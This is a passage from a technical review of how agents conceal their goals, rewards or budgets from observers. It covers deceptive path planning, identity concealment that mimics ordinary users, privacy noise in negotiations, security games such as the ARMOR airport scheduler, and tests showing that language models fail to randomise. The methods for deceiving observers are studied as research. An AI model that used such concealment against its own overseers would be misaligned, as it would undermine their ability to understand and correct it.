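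One version of the anti-reward has a flaw, though. It scores each action by −ln p, where p is the action's probability under a nearly optimal exponential policy. In the paper's example, three destinations are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15, so each extra point of reward subtracts 2 points of anti-reward. The formula of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch implies that the relation is always linear over a whole run, because the v terms cancel. All policies that earn exactly the floor therefore tie, including the maximum-entropy policy that the algorithm should replace. This version did well in the experiments, but presumably because the solver happened to return a good one of the tied policies.

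The algorithm also brings back the original problem because its policies are deterministic, which makes the next action easier to predict. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge the determinism and suggest computing several misleading policies and picking one at random for each run. Every policy in the mixture meets the floor, so the mixture does too, and a mixture of five hid the rewards about as well as a single policy. But the agent follows the chosen policy for the whole run, so an observer who recognises it early can predict the remaining actions.

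The experiments also included observers who knew that the agent was being deceptive. These observers grouped the places the agent visited into clusters and inferred rewards from one cluster, chosen either at random or because the agent visited it most. Both methods did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But they are simple, and an observer who knew the algorithm and the floor could search for rewards that would have made the algorithm produce the observed policy. That attack should be tested before anyone relies on the defence.

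### Hiding the task among other tasks

If the observer has a short list of possible goals, the agent can try to satisfy all of them. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues simulated an agent that had to deliver supplies to one of four bases (*Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications*, 2019). The agent had to be at the blue base at steps 9 and 10, then visited the yellow, green and red bases at set times up to step 30. It completed its real task with probability 0.95, and the observer's uncertainty about which base mattered was 1.999 bits out of a possible 2.

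The agent hid its goal by following a timetable, not by moving unpredictably. An observer who knows the four candidate tasks can't tell which is real, but can be fairly sure that the agent will be at the blue base at step 9. So an agent can hide its goal without hiding its next action, and the reverse is also possible. In this case the agent travels about 20 extra steps, which the method doesn't penalize.

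The result also depends on the observer being naive. Hibbard and colleagues assume that the observer weights each task by how reliably the agent completes it. A less naive observer might notice, for example, that only one base unloaded anything.

Other planners keep the destination ambiguous for as long as possible during a single journey. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) does this with a set of candidate reward functions, and its stated aim is to deceive over only one trace of behaviour. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the observer sees many journeys. The observer was a neural network that saw roughly the first half of each path, guessed which of five destinations the agent was heading for, and then learned the right answer.

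Over 400 journeys, the older methods lost most of their effect because they kept using similar paths, which the network learned to recognise. An agent that changed its policy after each journey also did worse, since it was always responding to what the observer had already learned. The new method adjusts the policy's starting point every few journeys to allow for how the observer will learn next. It kept the observer's confidence in the true destination lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. But when simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, they caught it more often as the number of journeys grew, whichever method it used. The agent also saw the observer's predictions after every journey, which a real agent rarely would.

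### Looking ordinary

An agent may want to hide that it has a special task at all. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) studies a player who has to win a game while behaving like an average player. One example is an attacker who tries to overload a server while looking like a normal customer.

They measure concealment by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the attacker's runs and an average player's. The chance that n runs by an average player would look like the attacker's is roughly exp(−n × D), so even a small difference becomes detectable after enough runs. Suppose ordinary drones over a city fly in all four directions equally often, and a patrol drone follows the maximum-entropy policy with a floor of 9. D is then 0.45, and the chance that ten flights by an ordinary drone would look like the patrol drone's is about 1%.

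More randomness helps here only if ordinary behaviour is random. A patrol that chose its headings uniformly at random would stand out among drones that nearly always flew north. If it did something that ordinary drones never do, D would be infinite, and a single sighting could expose it. An attacker would also look suspicious if it learned by testing the server's responses, so Karabag and colleagues give a method for learning from the server's interactions with ordinary customers.

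Some agents have to reveal information to do their job. For example, a fitness tracker may need to report to a service what kind of exercise its owner is doing without revealing the owner's daily habits. In *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary*, Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2021) simulated a user who can choose among three sensors at each step. The adversary updates its beliefs after each reading, and the user stops sharing when the adversary becomes too confident about the secret.

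With a limit of 65% confidence, a user who chose each sensor based on the adversary's current beliefs could share about 105 readings. A user who chose at random could share only three or four, and the service learned less of what it needed. Raising the limit to 95% increased these figures to about 780 for the careful user and eight or nine for the random one. The random user did badly because it often picked a sensor that exposed the secret. The careful user saw everything the adversary saw and could track the adversary's beliefs exactly, an advantage that may not exist in practice.

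### Does private training hide the rewards?

Differential privacy is a formal way to limit what behaviour reveals. A training method is differentially private if a small change to its input can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget (some versions also allow a small probability of failure). When the input is a private reward function, very similar reward functions lead to similar distributions of policies.

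In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested whether private training protects the rewards. They trained agents with eight private methods on 24 grid maps, using nine privacy budgets from 0.1 to infinity (no privacy). An attacker who knew the map and the policy then looked for rewards that would make this policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The distance between the inferred and true rewards didn't depend on the budget, so Prakash and colleagues conclude that private training fails to protect the reward function.

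A flat result could also mean that the attack works badly at every budget. For six of the seven private methods based on neural networks, the smallest budget required noise with a standard deviation about 94,000 times the largest change it had to hide. A policy trained with that much noise should contain almost no trace of the rewards. If the attack did just as well on that policy as on one trained without noise, it may have recovered little from either. The attack did find the obstacles and valuable areas on some maps shown in the paper, but the experiment doesn't show how much protection private training gives.

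The guarantee itself gives a better reason for doubt, because it covers only reward functions that are close together. Chirra and colleagues point out that two such functions can rank all policies in the same order. In that case, preventing an observer from telling them apart hides nothing the observer is likely to care about.

Chirra and colleagues also tested a private method that adds noise to the agent's estimates of its actions' value. The correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.09 to 0.31 in three settings, compared with 0.03 to 0.30 for the better version of Max Misinformation and 0.22 to 0.67 for the other. Noise therefore hid the rewards about as well as deliberate deception. Its main drawback was that the agent's performance varied too much for an operator to set a reward floor.

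### Hiding a budget in a negotiation

Rani's negotiation study applies differential privacy to the behaviour itself. The buyer's agent starts from a fixed plan that raises its offer in each round and reaches the full budget in the last one. It adds random noise to these offers, mostly in the early rounds, and caps each offer at the budget.

The noise more than halved the share of budgets that an observer could infer, to 33–40%. The budgets ranged from $2,000 to $8,000, and an inference counted as correct if it was within about $300. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, which just met the study's goal of 90%, but the share that failed more than tripled.

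The agent with noise also met the goal of taking no more than 1.5 times as long as the agent without noise. The study reports convergence ratios of 1.54 with noise and 1.08 without, and dividing the first by the second gives a slowdown of 1.43.

The measure of how well the buyer did is more misleading. Rani divides the final price by the buyer's budget, calls the result "surplus", and treats a higher value as better. With noise, the agent paid 90.8% of its budget instead of 89.0%, which is worse for a buyer, but the paper presents this as a slight improvement. The saving fell from 11.0% of the budget to 9.2%, or 84% of what it had been, so by this measure the agent would have missed the goal of keeping 90% of its performance.

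A separate set of runs with different amounts of noise shows what the buyer pays for privacy.

| Noise level | Budgets inferred correctly | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average saving, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 93.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 91.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 91.8% | 9.2% |
| 0.50 | 30.0% | 90.5% | 6.8% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 90.5% | 4.6% |

The buyer wants to hide its budget mainly to avoid overpaying. But at the highest noise level, the buyer loses more than half its saving before the seller tries to exploit what it knows.

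The formal guarantee doesn't cover the agent Rani tested. It assumes that the agent caps its offers at a publicly known ceiling, whereas the tested agent capped them at its secret budget. Even with a public ceiling, the guarantee would be very weak. By the paper's formula, the privacy loss in each round is 1 divided by the noise level. At the main setting, the noise is at most 0.25 in the first two rounds and 0.05 in the third, so the total loss is at least 4 + 4 + 20 = 28. That would allow an observer's odds to change by a factor of e^28, or more than a trillion. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and relies on the experiments instead.

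Capping offers at the secret budget also gives the seller an easy way to find it. If a negotiation reaches the last round, the planned offer is the budget, and the noise is the same size as the tolerance for a correct inference. If both use the same scale, as seems likely, the final offer equals the budget half the time and is within the tolerance 84% of the time. A seller could take that offer as its estimate. Rani didn't test this strategy.

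The adaptive adversary in the study doesn't resolve these doubts. It was supposed to be stronger than the ordinary adversaries but did worse than one of them. It inferred 34.1% of budgets correctly, while a random forest (a collection of decision trees) trained without the noise got 40.2%. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what a well-designed attack could achieve.

All these adversaries only watched the agent. A seller who can also ask questions like "would you pay $5,000?" can halve the range of possible budgets with each answer. If the agent accepts any price within its budget, the seller needs at most four questions to find that budget to within $300. Noise in the agent's own offers does not prevent this.

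In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) consider an adversary that does send probes. Each probe changes what the agent wants, and the adversary uses the responses to infer the agent's budget or other limits. To test a proposed budget, the adversary checks whether the responses satisfy a set of inequalities that must hold if the agent is doing the best it can within that budget. It treats the budgets that pass by a wide margin as the most plausible.

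The agent's defence is to respond as if its limits were slightly different, so that its real limits only just pass the adversary's test. The agent chooses how far to reduce the margin by which they pass, and the method finds the smallest departure from the real limits that achieves this reduction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the same approach for a radar that hides its utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, by performing slightly worse. The defence targets one inference method, so the agent has to know how the adversary will analyse its responses. It may also have to exceed its real limits, which a buyer with a fixed budget can't do.

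## Is maximum entropy the right aim when the adversary's interests are known?

An operator can maximise entropy without knowing anything about the adversary, which is the main argument for the 2006 paper's approach. An operator who knows how much damage each attack would do can concentrate on the worst ones, and the best policy is then usually less random.

### One guard and two sites

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two sites each night, and the sites are worth 3 and 1 to their owner. An attack destroys a site unless it is guarded. The attacker knows the guard's probabilities but not tonight's choice. If the guard is at the more valuable site with probability p, an attack there causes an expected loss of 3(1 − p), and an attack on the other site causes an expected loss of p.

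| Chance of guarding the richer site | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss if the richer site is attacked | Expected loss if the poorer site is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy makes the expected loss equal at both sites, because otherwise the guard could reduce the larger loss by spending more time at that site. Guarding the richer site three nights in four limits the expected loss to 0.75, whichever site is attacked. An even split has the highest entropy, but its expected loss can be twice as large. A guard who always stays at the richer site loses at most 1, so in this example a completely predictable guard is safer than a maximally random one.

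A reward floor can correct this, but only if the operator happens to choose the right one. If the guard earns the value of the site it protects, a floor of 2.5 gives exactly the three-in-four policy, but the operator can't derive 2.5 from the entropy calculation.

Suppose three sites are worth 3, 2 and 1. The best policy puts the guard at the richest site 60% of the time and at the middle one 40%, which limits the loss to 1.2. The guard never visits the poorest site, where an attack can't cause a loss of more than 1 anyway. A maximum-entropy policy can't match this with any floor, because it follows the exponential rule, which gives every site some probability and so sends the guard to the poorest site on some nights. Even with the best floor, the loss can reach 1.40.

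The guarantee of 0.75 doesn't depend on what the attacker wants, so the operator only has to know its own losses. Knowing the attacker's preferences can reduce the loss further. Suppose the poorer site is worth 3 to the attacker and the richer one 1. If the guard protects the poorer site 70% of the time, the attacker will still prefer it, because it expects to gain 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 there and 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 at the richer site. The operator's expected loss is then 0.3. But if the operator has misjudged the attacker and it attacks the richer site, the expected loss is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

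### Committing to a policy first

The guard in the last example benefits from letting the attacker know its probabilities. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it and picks the best response. In their later paper, Paruchuri and colleagues illustrate the leader's advantage with a small table of payoffs. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

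| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with row 1 whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays column 1, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to row 2, the follower plays column 2 and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to choosing each row half the time, the follower's expected payoff is 0.5 from column 1 and 1 from column 2, so it plays column 2 and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

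The leader can do slightly better still. If it plays row 1 with probability q, the follower expects q from column 1 and 2(1 − q) from column 2, so it prefers column 2 when q is below 2/3. The leader's payoff is then 3 + q, which approaches 3.67 as q approaches 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent and is usually assumed to break ties in the leader's favour. If it didn't, the leader would get only 1.67, so a cautious leader would stay just below 2/3.

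The leader in this game plays row 1 as often as it can while the follower still chooses column 2. It isn't trying to be hard to predict, so the entropy of its strategy is incidental.

A commitment works only if the follower believes it, since a leader who has promised row 2 would gain by switching to row 1 at the last moment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the standard justification, that a defender can build a reputation for a particular policy. But a reputation requires observers, and *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that many attackers do little surveillance and that some defenders, such as plain-clothes police, are hard to observe.

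In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. Guarding the richer site three nights in four limits the loss to 0.75 in both cases. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends part of this result to games that aren't zero-sum. If the attacker can strike only one target, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of that group, then the best policy to commit to is also an equilibrium policy when both sides choose at the same time. This may not hold if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

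### The scheduler at Los Angeles airport

Police rarely know what kind of attacker to expect. A Bayesian Stackelberg game allows for several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. Earlier methods merged these types into a single attacker, each of whose actions specifies what every type would do. With four types and eight actions each, the merged attacker has 8^4 = 4,096 actions.

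Paruchuri and colleagues avoided the merger with an algorithm called DOBSS, short for "Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver". It treats each type separately, because each responds to the leader's policy regardless of what the others do. For each type, let a be its best available payoff, and let q_j be 1 if it attacks target j and 0 if it doesn't. The program requires, for every target,

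0 ≤ a − (the type's expected payoff from j) ≤ (1 − q_j) × M,

where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality means that no target pays more than a. For the target the type attacks, the right-hand side is 0, so that target must pay exactly a, which makes it a best response. For every other target, M is so large that the right-hand inequality has no effect.

Subject to these conditions, DOBSS maximises the leader's average payoff over all types. That payoff contains products of the leader's probabilities and the q's, so the algorithm replaces each product with a new variable. This gives a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. The solving time can still grow exponentially, but the method is much faster in practice. On airport data with 784 possible deployments of dog teams and four attacker types, it finished within 80 seconds.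 An earlier method couldn't handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe how the airport police used DOBSS in a scheduler called ARMOR. From August 2007 the police used it to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and from November also to assign dog teams to the eight terminals. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack would do and on the chance of catching the attacker, which heavy traffic lowers. The game isn't zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint, but ARMOR warns them when this conflicts with the calculated probabilities, because frequent changes would undo the optimisation.

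Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform random ones, which have the highest possible entropy. Three dog teams scored higher under ARMOR than six did under uniform assignment (1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday). These scores are payoffs calculated from the model, not measurements of the airport's safety. DOBSS maximises this score, so with equal numbers of teams it couldn't have scored lower than uniform assignment. The size of its advantage is only as reliable as the payoffs assumed in the model. In tests with two attacker types, the policy stayed the same as the probability of each type varied between 10% and 90%, but errors in the payoffs could matter more.

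The evidence from the airport is weaker. The police were very positive after a six-month trial and kept the system. They made several arrests at checkpoints it had scheduled, mostly of people trying to drive weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled experiment. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints in a pattern that an observer could learn, so even if security improved, any kind of randomness could have been the cause, rather than ARMOR's weighting.

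### Attackers who have watched only briefly

ARMOR assumes that attackers know the police's probabilities. An attacker who has watched for a few days has only a rough estimate of them, and the best policy against such an attacker can be even less random.

Suppose the attacker of the two sites starts with no idea where the guard tends to be and updates its estimate by the rule of An and colleagues. After one night of watching, it will attack the richer site whatever it saw. Even if it saw the guard there, it estimates a 2/3 chance that the guard will be there again, so it expects to gain 3 × 1/3 = 1 at the richer site and 0.67 at the poorer. The guard should therefore always stay at the richer site, and the owner loses nothing.

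After watching for three nights, the attacker switches to the poorer site only if it saw the guard at the richer one every night. The guard should then be at the richer site about 83% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.69. The three-in-four policy loses 0.75, so knowing how long the attacker has watched reduces the loss by only 0.06. But if the operator wrongly assumes the attacker watched for one night and so always keeps the guard at the richer site, the loss is 1.

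Blum and colleagues proved that in any zero-sum game, a policy designed for a fully informed attacker does at least as well against one who knows less. ARMOR's game isn't zero-sum, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

An and colleagues measured how much a defender can lose in such games by ignoring the limits of surveillance. They generated random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. Compared with a defender who knew how many observations the attacker had made, one who assumed the attacker fully knew the defender's strategy did 49 points worse after one observation and 26 points worse after ten. Planning for ten observations when the attacker had made one lost 21 points, while planning for one when it had made ten lost 41, so a defender who is unsure of the number should guess high. They also found large gains from planning for limited surveillance when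 they used payoffs from the airport's dog patrols.

The gains were this large partly because the simulated attackers learned very slowly. They started by believing that all five targets were equally well protected, and An and colleagues' formula gave this belief as much weight as 55 observations. Ten real observations barely changed it, so the defender could predict which targets would look attractive and guard those more heavily. The advantage was smaller when the attackers' initial belief was closer to a sensible defence.

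### Patrols that weigh reward and entropy together

Whether randomness helps a patrol can depend on how much the attacker wants to avoid capture. *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who chooses where, when and for how long to attack. The attacker collects a reward for as long as the attack lasts, but incurs a penalty if caught by the patrol.

For example, a robot patrols ten sites, spending a minute at each. An attacker earns 1 point for each minute of an attack and loses M points if caught. If the robot follows a fixed circuit, an attacker who sees it leave a site can attack there for nine minutes and earn 9 points without being caught, however large M is. If the robot instead picks a site at random each minute, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of being caught in each minute of an attack, so the expected gain in the first minute is 1 − M/10.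 If M is more than 10, no attack is worthwhile.

Without a penalty, randomness loses its advantage. If the attacker also can't see the robot, the fixed circuit is better because the robot reaches the attacked site after 5.5 minutes on average instead of 10.

Yang and colleagues proved that when there is no penalty and each site yields a constant reward, the best patrol minimises the time it takes to reach or return to a site. They argue that the patrol should be more random when the penalty is high. The cases in between are hard to solve exactly, so Yang and colleagues balance the entropy rate against the largest reward an attacker could expect to collect between visits.

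One of their methods plans a short tour of all the sites and then skips each site with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half and there are many sites, the robot's choice of next site has about 2 bits of entropy, but the robot visits each site only once every two rounds on average. In their experiments, the combined methods left the attacker with a lower payoff than patrols designed only for maximum entropy or only for fast visits.

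### The changes in reward that entropy protects against

Adding entropy to the agent's objective is exactly right against one kind of adversary. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward against an adversary who can change the rewards. The adversary assigns each action a number q, with the q's adding up to 1, and the agent's reward for that action rises by ln(1/q).

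The adversary wants to minimize these bonuses, so it gives high values of q to the actions the agent takes most often. Its best choice is to set q equal to the agent's probabilities, by the same argument that makes entropy a lower bound on the number of questions. The average bonus then equals the policy's entropy in nats.

In one of their examples, two actions are worth 2 and 1. An agent that always takes the better action gets only 2 in the worst case, because the adversary can set that action's q to 1 and its bonus to 0. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy takes the better action 73% of the time and is certain to average at least 2.31.

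An attacker who chooses between sites changes the guard's rewards in a different way, which is why no maximum-entropy policy was best for the three sites. An operator who adds entropy to the objective is therefore implicitly assuming a particular adversary, and the temperature sets how large that adversary's changes to the rewards can be. An operator who expects some other kind of change can't rely on the theorem.

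Eysenbach and Levine also consider an agent that repeats a task until it happens to reach an unknown goal. Its best policy chooses each course of action in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is the right one. The same rule applies to the guesser with no memory, so here randomness helps the agent search rather than hide.

### Attackers who raise the agent's entropy

An attacker may want the agent to be more random. In *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) trained attackers that didn't know their victim's goal. The attackers watched the victim's moves and learned to steer towards situations where those moves varied the most.

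In the board game Breakthrough, this attacker won nearly all its games against a strong victim, while one trained on recorded wins and losses won about 40%. In Havannah, a harder game, this attacker did no better than one trained on random rewards. When a version with direct access to the victim's policy replaced one of three cooperating agents, the group's reward kept falling for the rest of the test.

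Fujimoto and colleagues have no clear explanation for the result in Breakthrough, but suggest that the victim's entropy may be high where its prospects are poor. This seems plausible, because a player has little reason to favour one move when all of them look bad. Random moves probably didn't cause the losses, since the victim always played its highest-rated move during evaluation.

The experiments therefore show that high entropy can be a sign of a problem, but not that an operator harms an agent by randomising it under a reward floor. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car surrounded by people, which shouldn't be equally likely to stop or go. A policy's total entropy doesn't distinguish that kind of randomness from a harmless random choice between two equally good routes.

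### Choosing an aim

Maximising entropy under a reward floor makes most sense when the operator can't list the possible attacks or estimate their damage, as in the humanitarian crisis in the 2006 paper. An operator who can do both should minimise the worst expected loss, even if the resulting policy is more predictable. Also using the attacker's preferences can reduce the loss further, but this seems justified only with good evidence for them, because being wrong about them can lead to a greater loss than ignoring them.

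Entropy is still useful as a second aim, since the best probabilities often leave some choices open. If a guard should be at the richer site three nights in four on average, a fixed rotation and a new random draw each night both achieve this. But an attacker who learns the rotation can wait for the night when the richer site is unguarded and destroy it, causing a loss of 3. Maximising entropy while keeping the three-in-four probability selects the nightly draw.

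Xu and colleagues use entropy in this way when they randomise schedules without changing how well each target is protected. The alternative is to compute the best defence against an attacker who can see part of the day's deployment. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) shows that a central step in this computation is NP-hard even in a basic case, so it probably has no efficient general solution. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the exact method could handle only 25 to 30 targets, while their maximum-entropy methods solved problems with 300 targets in under two minutes.

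## Do trained agents behave as the theory assumes?

The calculations so far assume that the agent acts on its stated probabilities and that nobody can predict its random draws. A drone meets both conditions if its software looks up the probabilities in a table and draws the heading with a good random number generator. Neither condition is guaranteed if the operator instead prompts a language model to choose the heading at random.

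Suppose the operator tells an agent to choose evenly among four headings, but it picks north 55% of the time and each of the others 15%. Its entropy is

0.55 × log2(1/0.55) + 0.45 × log2(1/0.15) = 0.474 + 1.232 = 1.71 bits,

which is still 85% of the maximum. The adversary needs 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.75 single-action questions on average instead of 2.25. Its first guess is right 55% of the time instead of 25%, so a fairly small loss of entropy more than doubles the success of a single guess. Real language models have done much worse than this.

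### Asking a model to choose at random

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three of Google's Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one on each request. They told the models to choose each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit their choices. Each model received the request 1,024 times, with no memory of earlier requests.

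An attacker who knows the frequencies will strike the server that the model inspects least. This succeeds 75% of the time against an agent that chooses evenly, and would succeed 85% of the time against the 55% agent above. It would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each almost never inspected at least one server.

Uneven probabilities are no easier for models to follow. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. Three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three have downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each request started a new conversation, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

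When the requested odds were uneven, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Luna in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. Replies to a request for two-to-one odds should have 0.92 bits of entropy, but they had almost none.

The models' actual frequencies differed from the requested ones by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. They were about as far off as an agent that hardly randomises, one that always picks the likelier letter and tosses a fair coin only when the odds are even, which would have an average error of 15.4 points.

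When Foster asked for even odds, Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time and Haiku 63%. Gemini chose it 51% of the time overall, but 35% when the prompt listed it first and 67% when the prompt listed it second. An adversary who knows the order of the options can therefore predict Gemini's choice better than the overall figure suggests.

Written reasoning didn't help. Qwen's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Foster also had the models play a game in which the best strategy is to randomize, and read a sample of their replies. In every sampled reply, Gemma and Qwen computed the right probabilities but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

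Studies of older models found the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. On five tasks with stated probabilities, its choices were on average a total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, but its descriptions of the same distributions were within 0.03. So an operator can't check an agent's policy by asking the agent to describe it.

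Training models to follow instructions seems to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues compared three models with their versions from before this training, and the earlier version was closer to the requested probabilities each time. In the OLMo 2 family, the average distance from the requested probabilities rose at each stage of training, from 0.24 to 0.44. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports a similar advantage for models without this training, and tests them in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows their move probabilities. But the earlier versions aren't reliable either, since each of the three in Jang and colleagues' comparison badly missed at least two of five targets.

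An adversary may be able to learn how an agent tends to behave without watching it. Many operators use the same few models, and anyone can query those models thousands of times in an afternoon. Foster warns that experience against one agent could help an opponent exploit others built on the same model, if their prompts and settings are similar. Nobody has yet shown how well such knowledge carries over to real deployments, but it could save an adversary most of the time otherwise needed to learn an unknown policy.

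### Why a higher temperature doesn't fix this

A language model scores every possible next token, and software then draws one at random. The temperature t works as it does in the exponential rule, so a token that scores lower than another by some gap is less likely by a factor of exp(gap/t).

On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's scores for its top two answers differed by more than 14. With a gap of 14 and a temperature of 1, the model would give the second answer about once for every 1.2 million times it gave the first. At a temperature of 2, the highest the provider allows, the ratio would be about 1 to 1,100. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 16.5, but unrelated tokens would then also become likely and the reply would turn into nonsense. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10 with other models, but the choices still failed statistical tests and the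 models often didn't answer in the required form.

The gaps also differ between questions, so no single temperature gives the right odds for all of them. In Foster's tests, higher temperatures pushed choices towards 50:50, which helps only if the operator wants even odds.

If the model reasons before it answers, the temperature mainly varies the wording of the reasoning. Two replies can differ in almost every sentence and still recommend the same heading, and the reasoning has usually determined the heading before the model writes it. An action can also take several tokens. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so randomness in that token doesn't affect the direction.

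### Patterns in repeated choices

A model that sees its previous choices can correct its frequencies. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row with a record of the earlier ones. When the odds were even, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time.

These five models did this by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, while a fair coin would switch in half of them. An adversary who always guessed the other letter would be right just as often as the models switched. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so anyone who had seen nine of its choices could work out the tenth. Fair tosses would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48. When Foster asked for one letter with probability one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, where about 12 would be expected.

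These agents resemble the patroller who changes area every hour. They choose each action with the right overall frequency, but their path entropy is low. An operator who tests an agent should therefore count how often it picks each action and also check how well its past choices predict the next one.

Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked random digits while shown a list of its earlier picks. The frequencies were roughly right, but the model tended to avoid digits it had picked recently. When they asked for 1,024 digits in a single reply, the digits sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also reports counts that are too regular when a model gives ten answers at once.

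Models don't sample accurately enough in long lists either. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When the models produced 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions. When the numbers came from 1,000 separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed on all 15.

### Drawing the action outside the model

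Language models are much better at using a random number than at producing one. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. A model can then choose J with probability 1/3, for example, by choosing it whenever the number is below 1/3. The errors in the table are in percentage points, and the last column gives the average error that perfect randomisation would produce by chance in a sample of the same size.

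| Model | Average error without the tool | Average error with the tool | Error expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The tool worked this well because the models almost always used it and Foster had specified the probabilities. They used it less consistently when they had to choose their own strategy in a version of matching pennies. In this game, Row does better when the two players' choices match, and Column does better when they differ. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, called Top. Row should still play Top half the time, because Column's prizes haven't changed and Column could exploit any other odds.

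When Top's prize was largest, the models without the tool played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. People in an earlier experiment played it 96% of the time. If Row always plays Top, Column can earn a third more than it would against Row's best strategy.

Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision, and Foster found no statistically clear way to exploit either Haiku or Luna when the tool was available. Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize for Top was raised. An opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against Gemma and three of the other models. Foster therefore suggests that operators who know the right probabilities specify them as well as supplying the tool. Having ordinary software draw the action, as in the earlier bargaining example, seems safer still because randomisation then doesn't depend on the model using the tool.

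The draw also has to be unpredictable. Most random number generators compute their whole sequence from a starting value called the seed. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to pick a number, separate runs kept producing the same results, probably because the system reset the seed each time. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow this instruction. Gu and colleagues suggest using a generator that keeps its state between calls.

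A guessable seed can defeat the defence even when the frequencies look correct. If a generator has only a million possible seeds, its entire output has at most 20 bits of entropy. An even choice among four headings uses 2 bits, so an adversary who knows the code could probably identify the seed after seeing about ten headings, then compute all the later ones. An operator can avoid this with the kind of generator used to create encryption keys.

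### What queries reveal about a trained policy

Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) don't usually have trouble randomising, because a neural network calculates the probabilities and ordinary code draws the action. But the policy may contain information about the agent's training environment.

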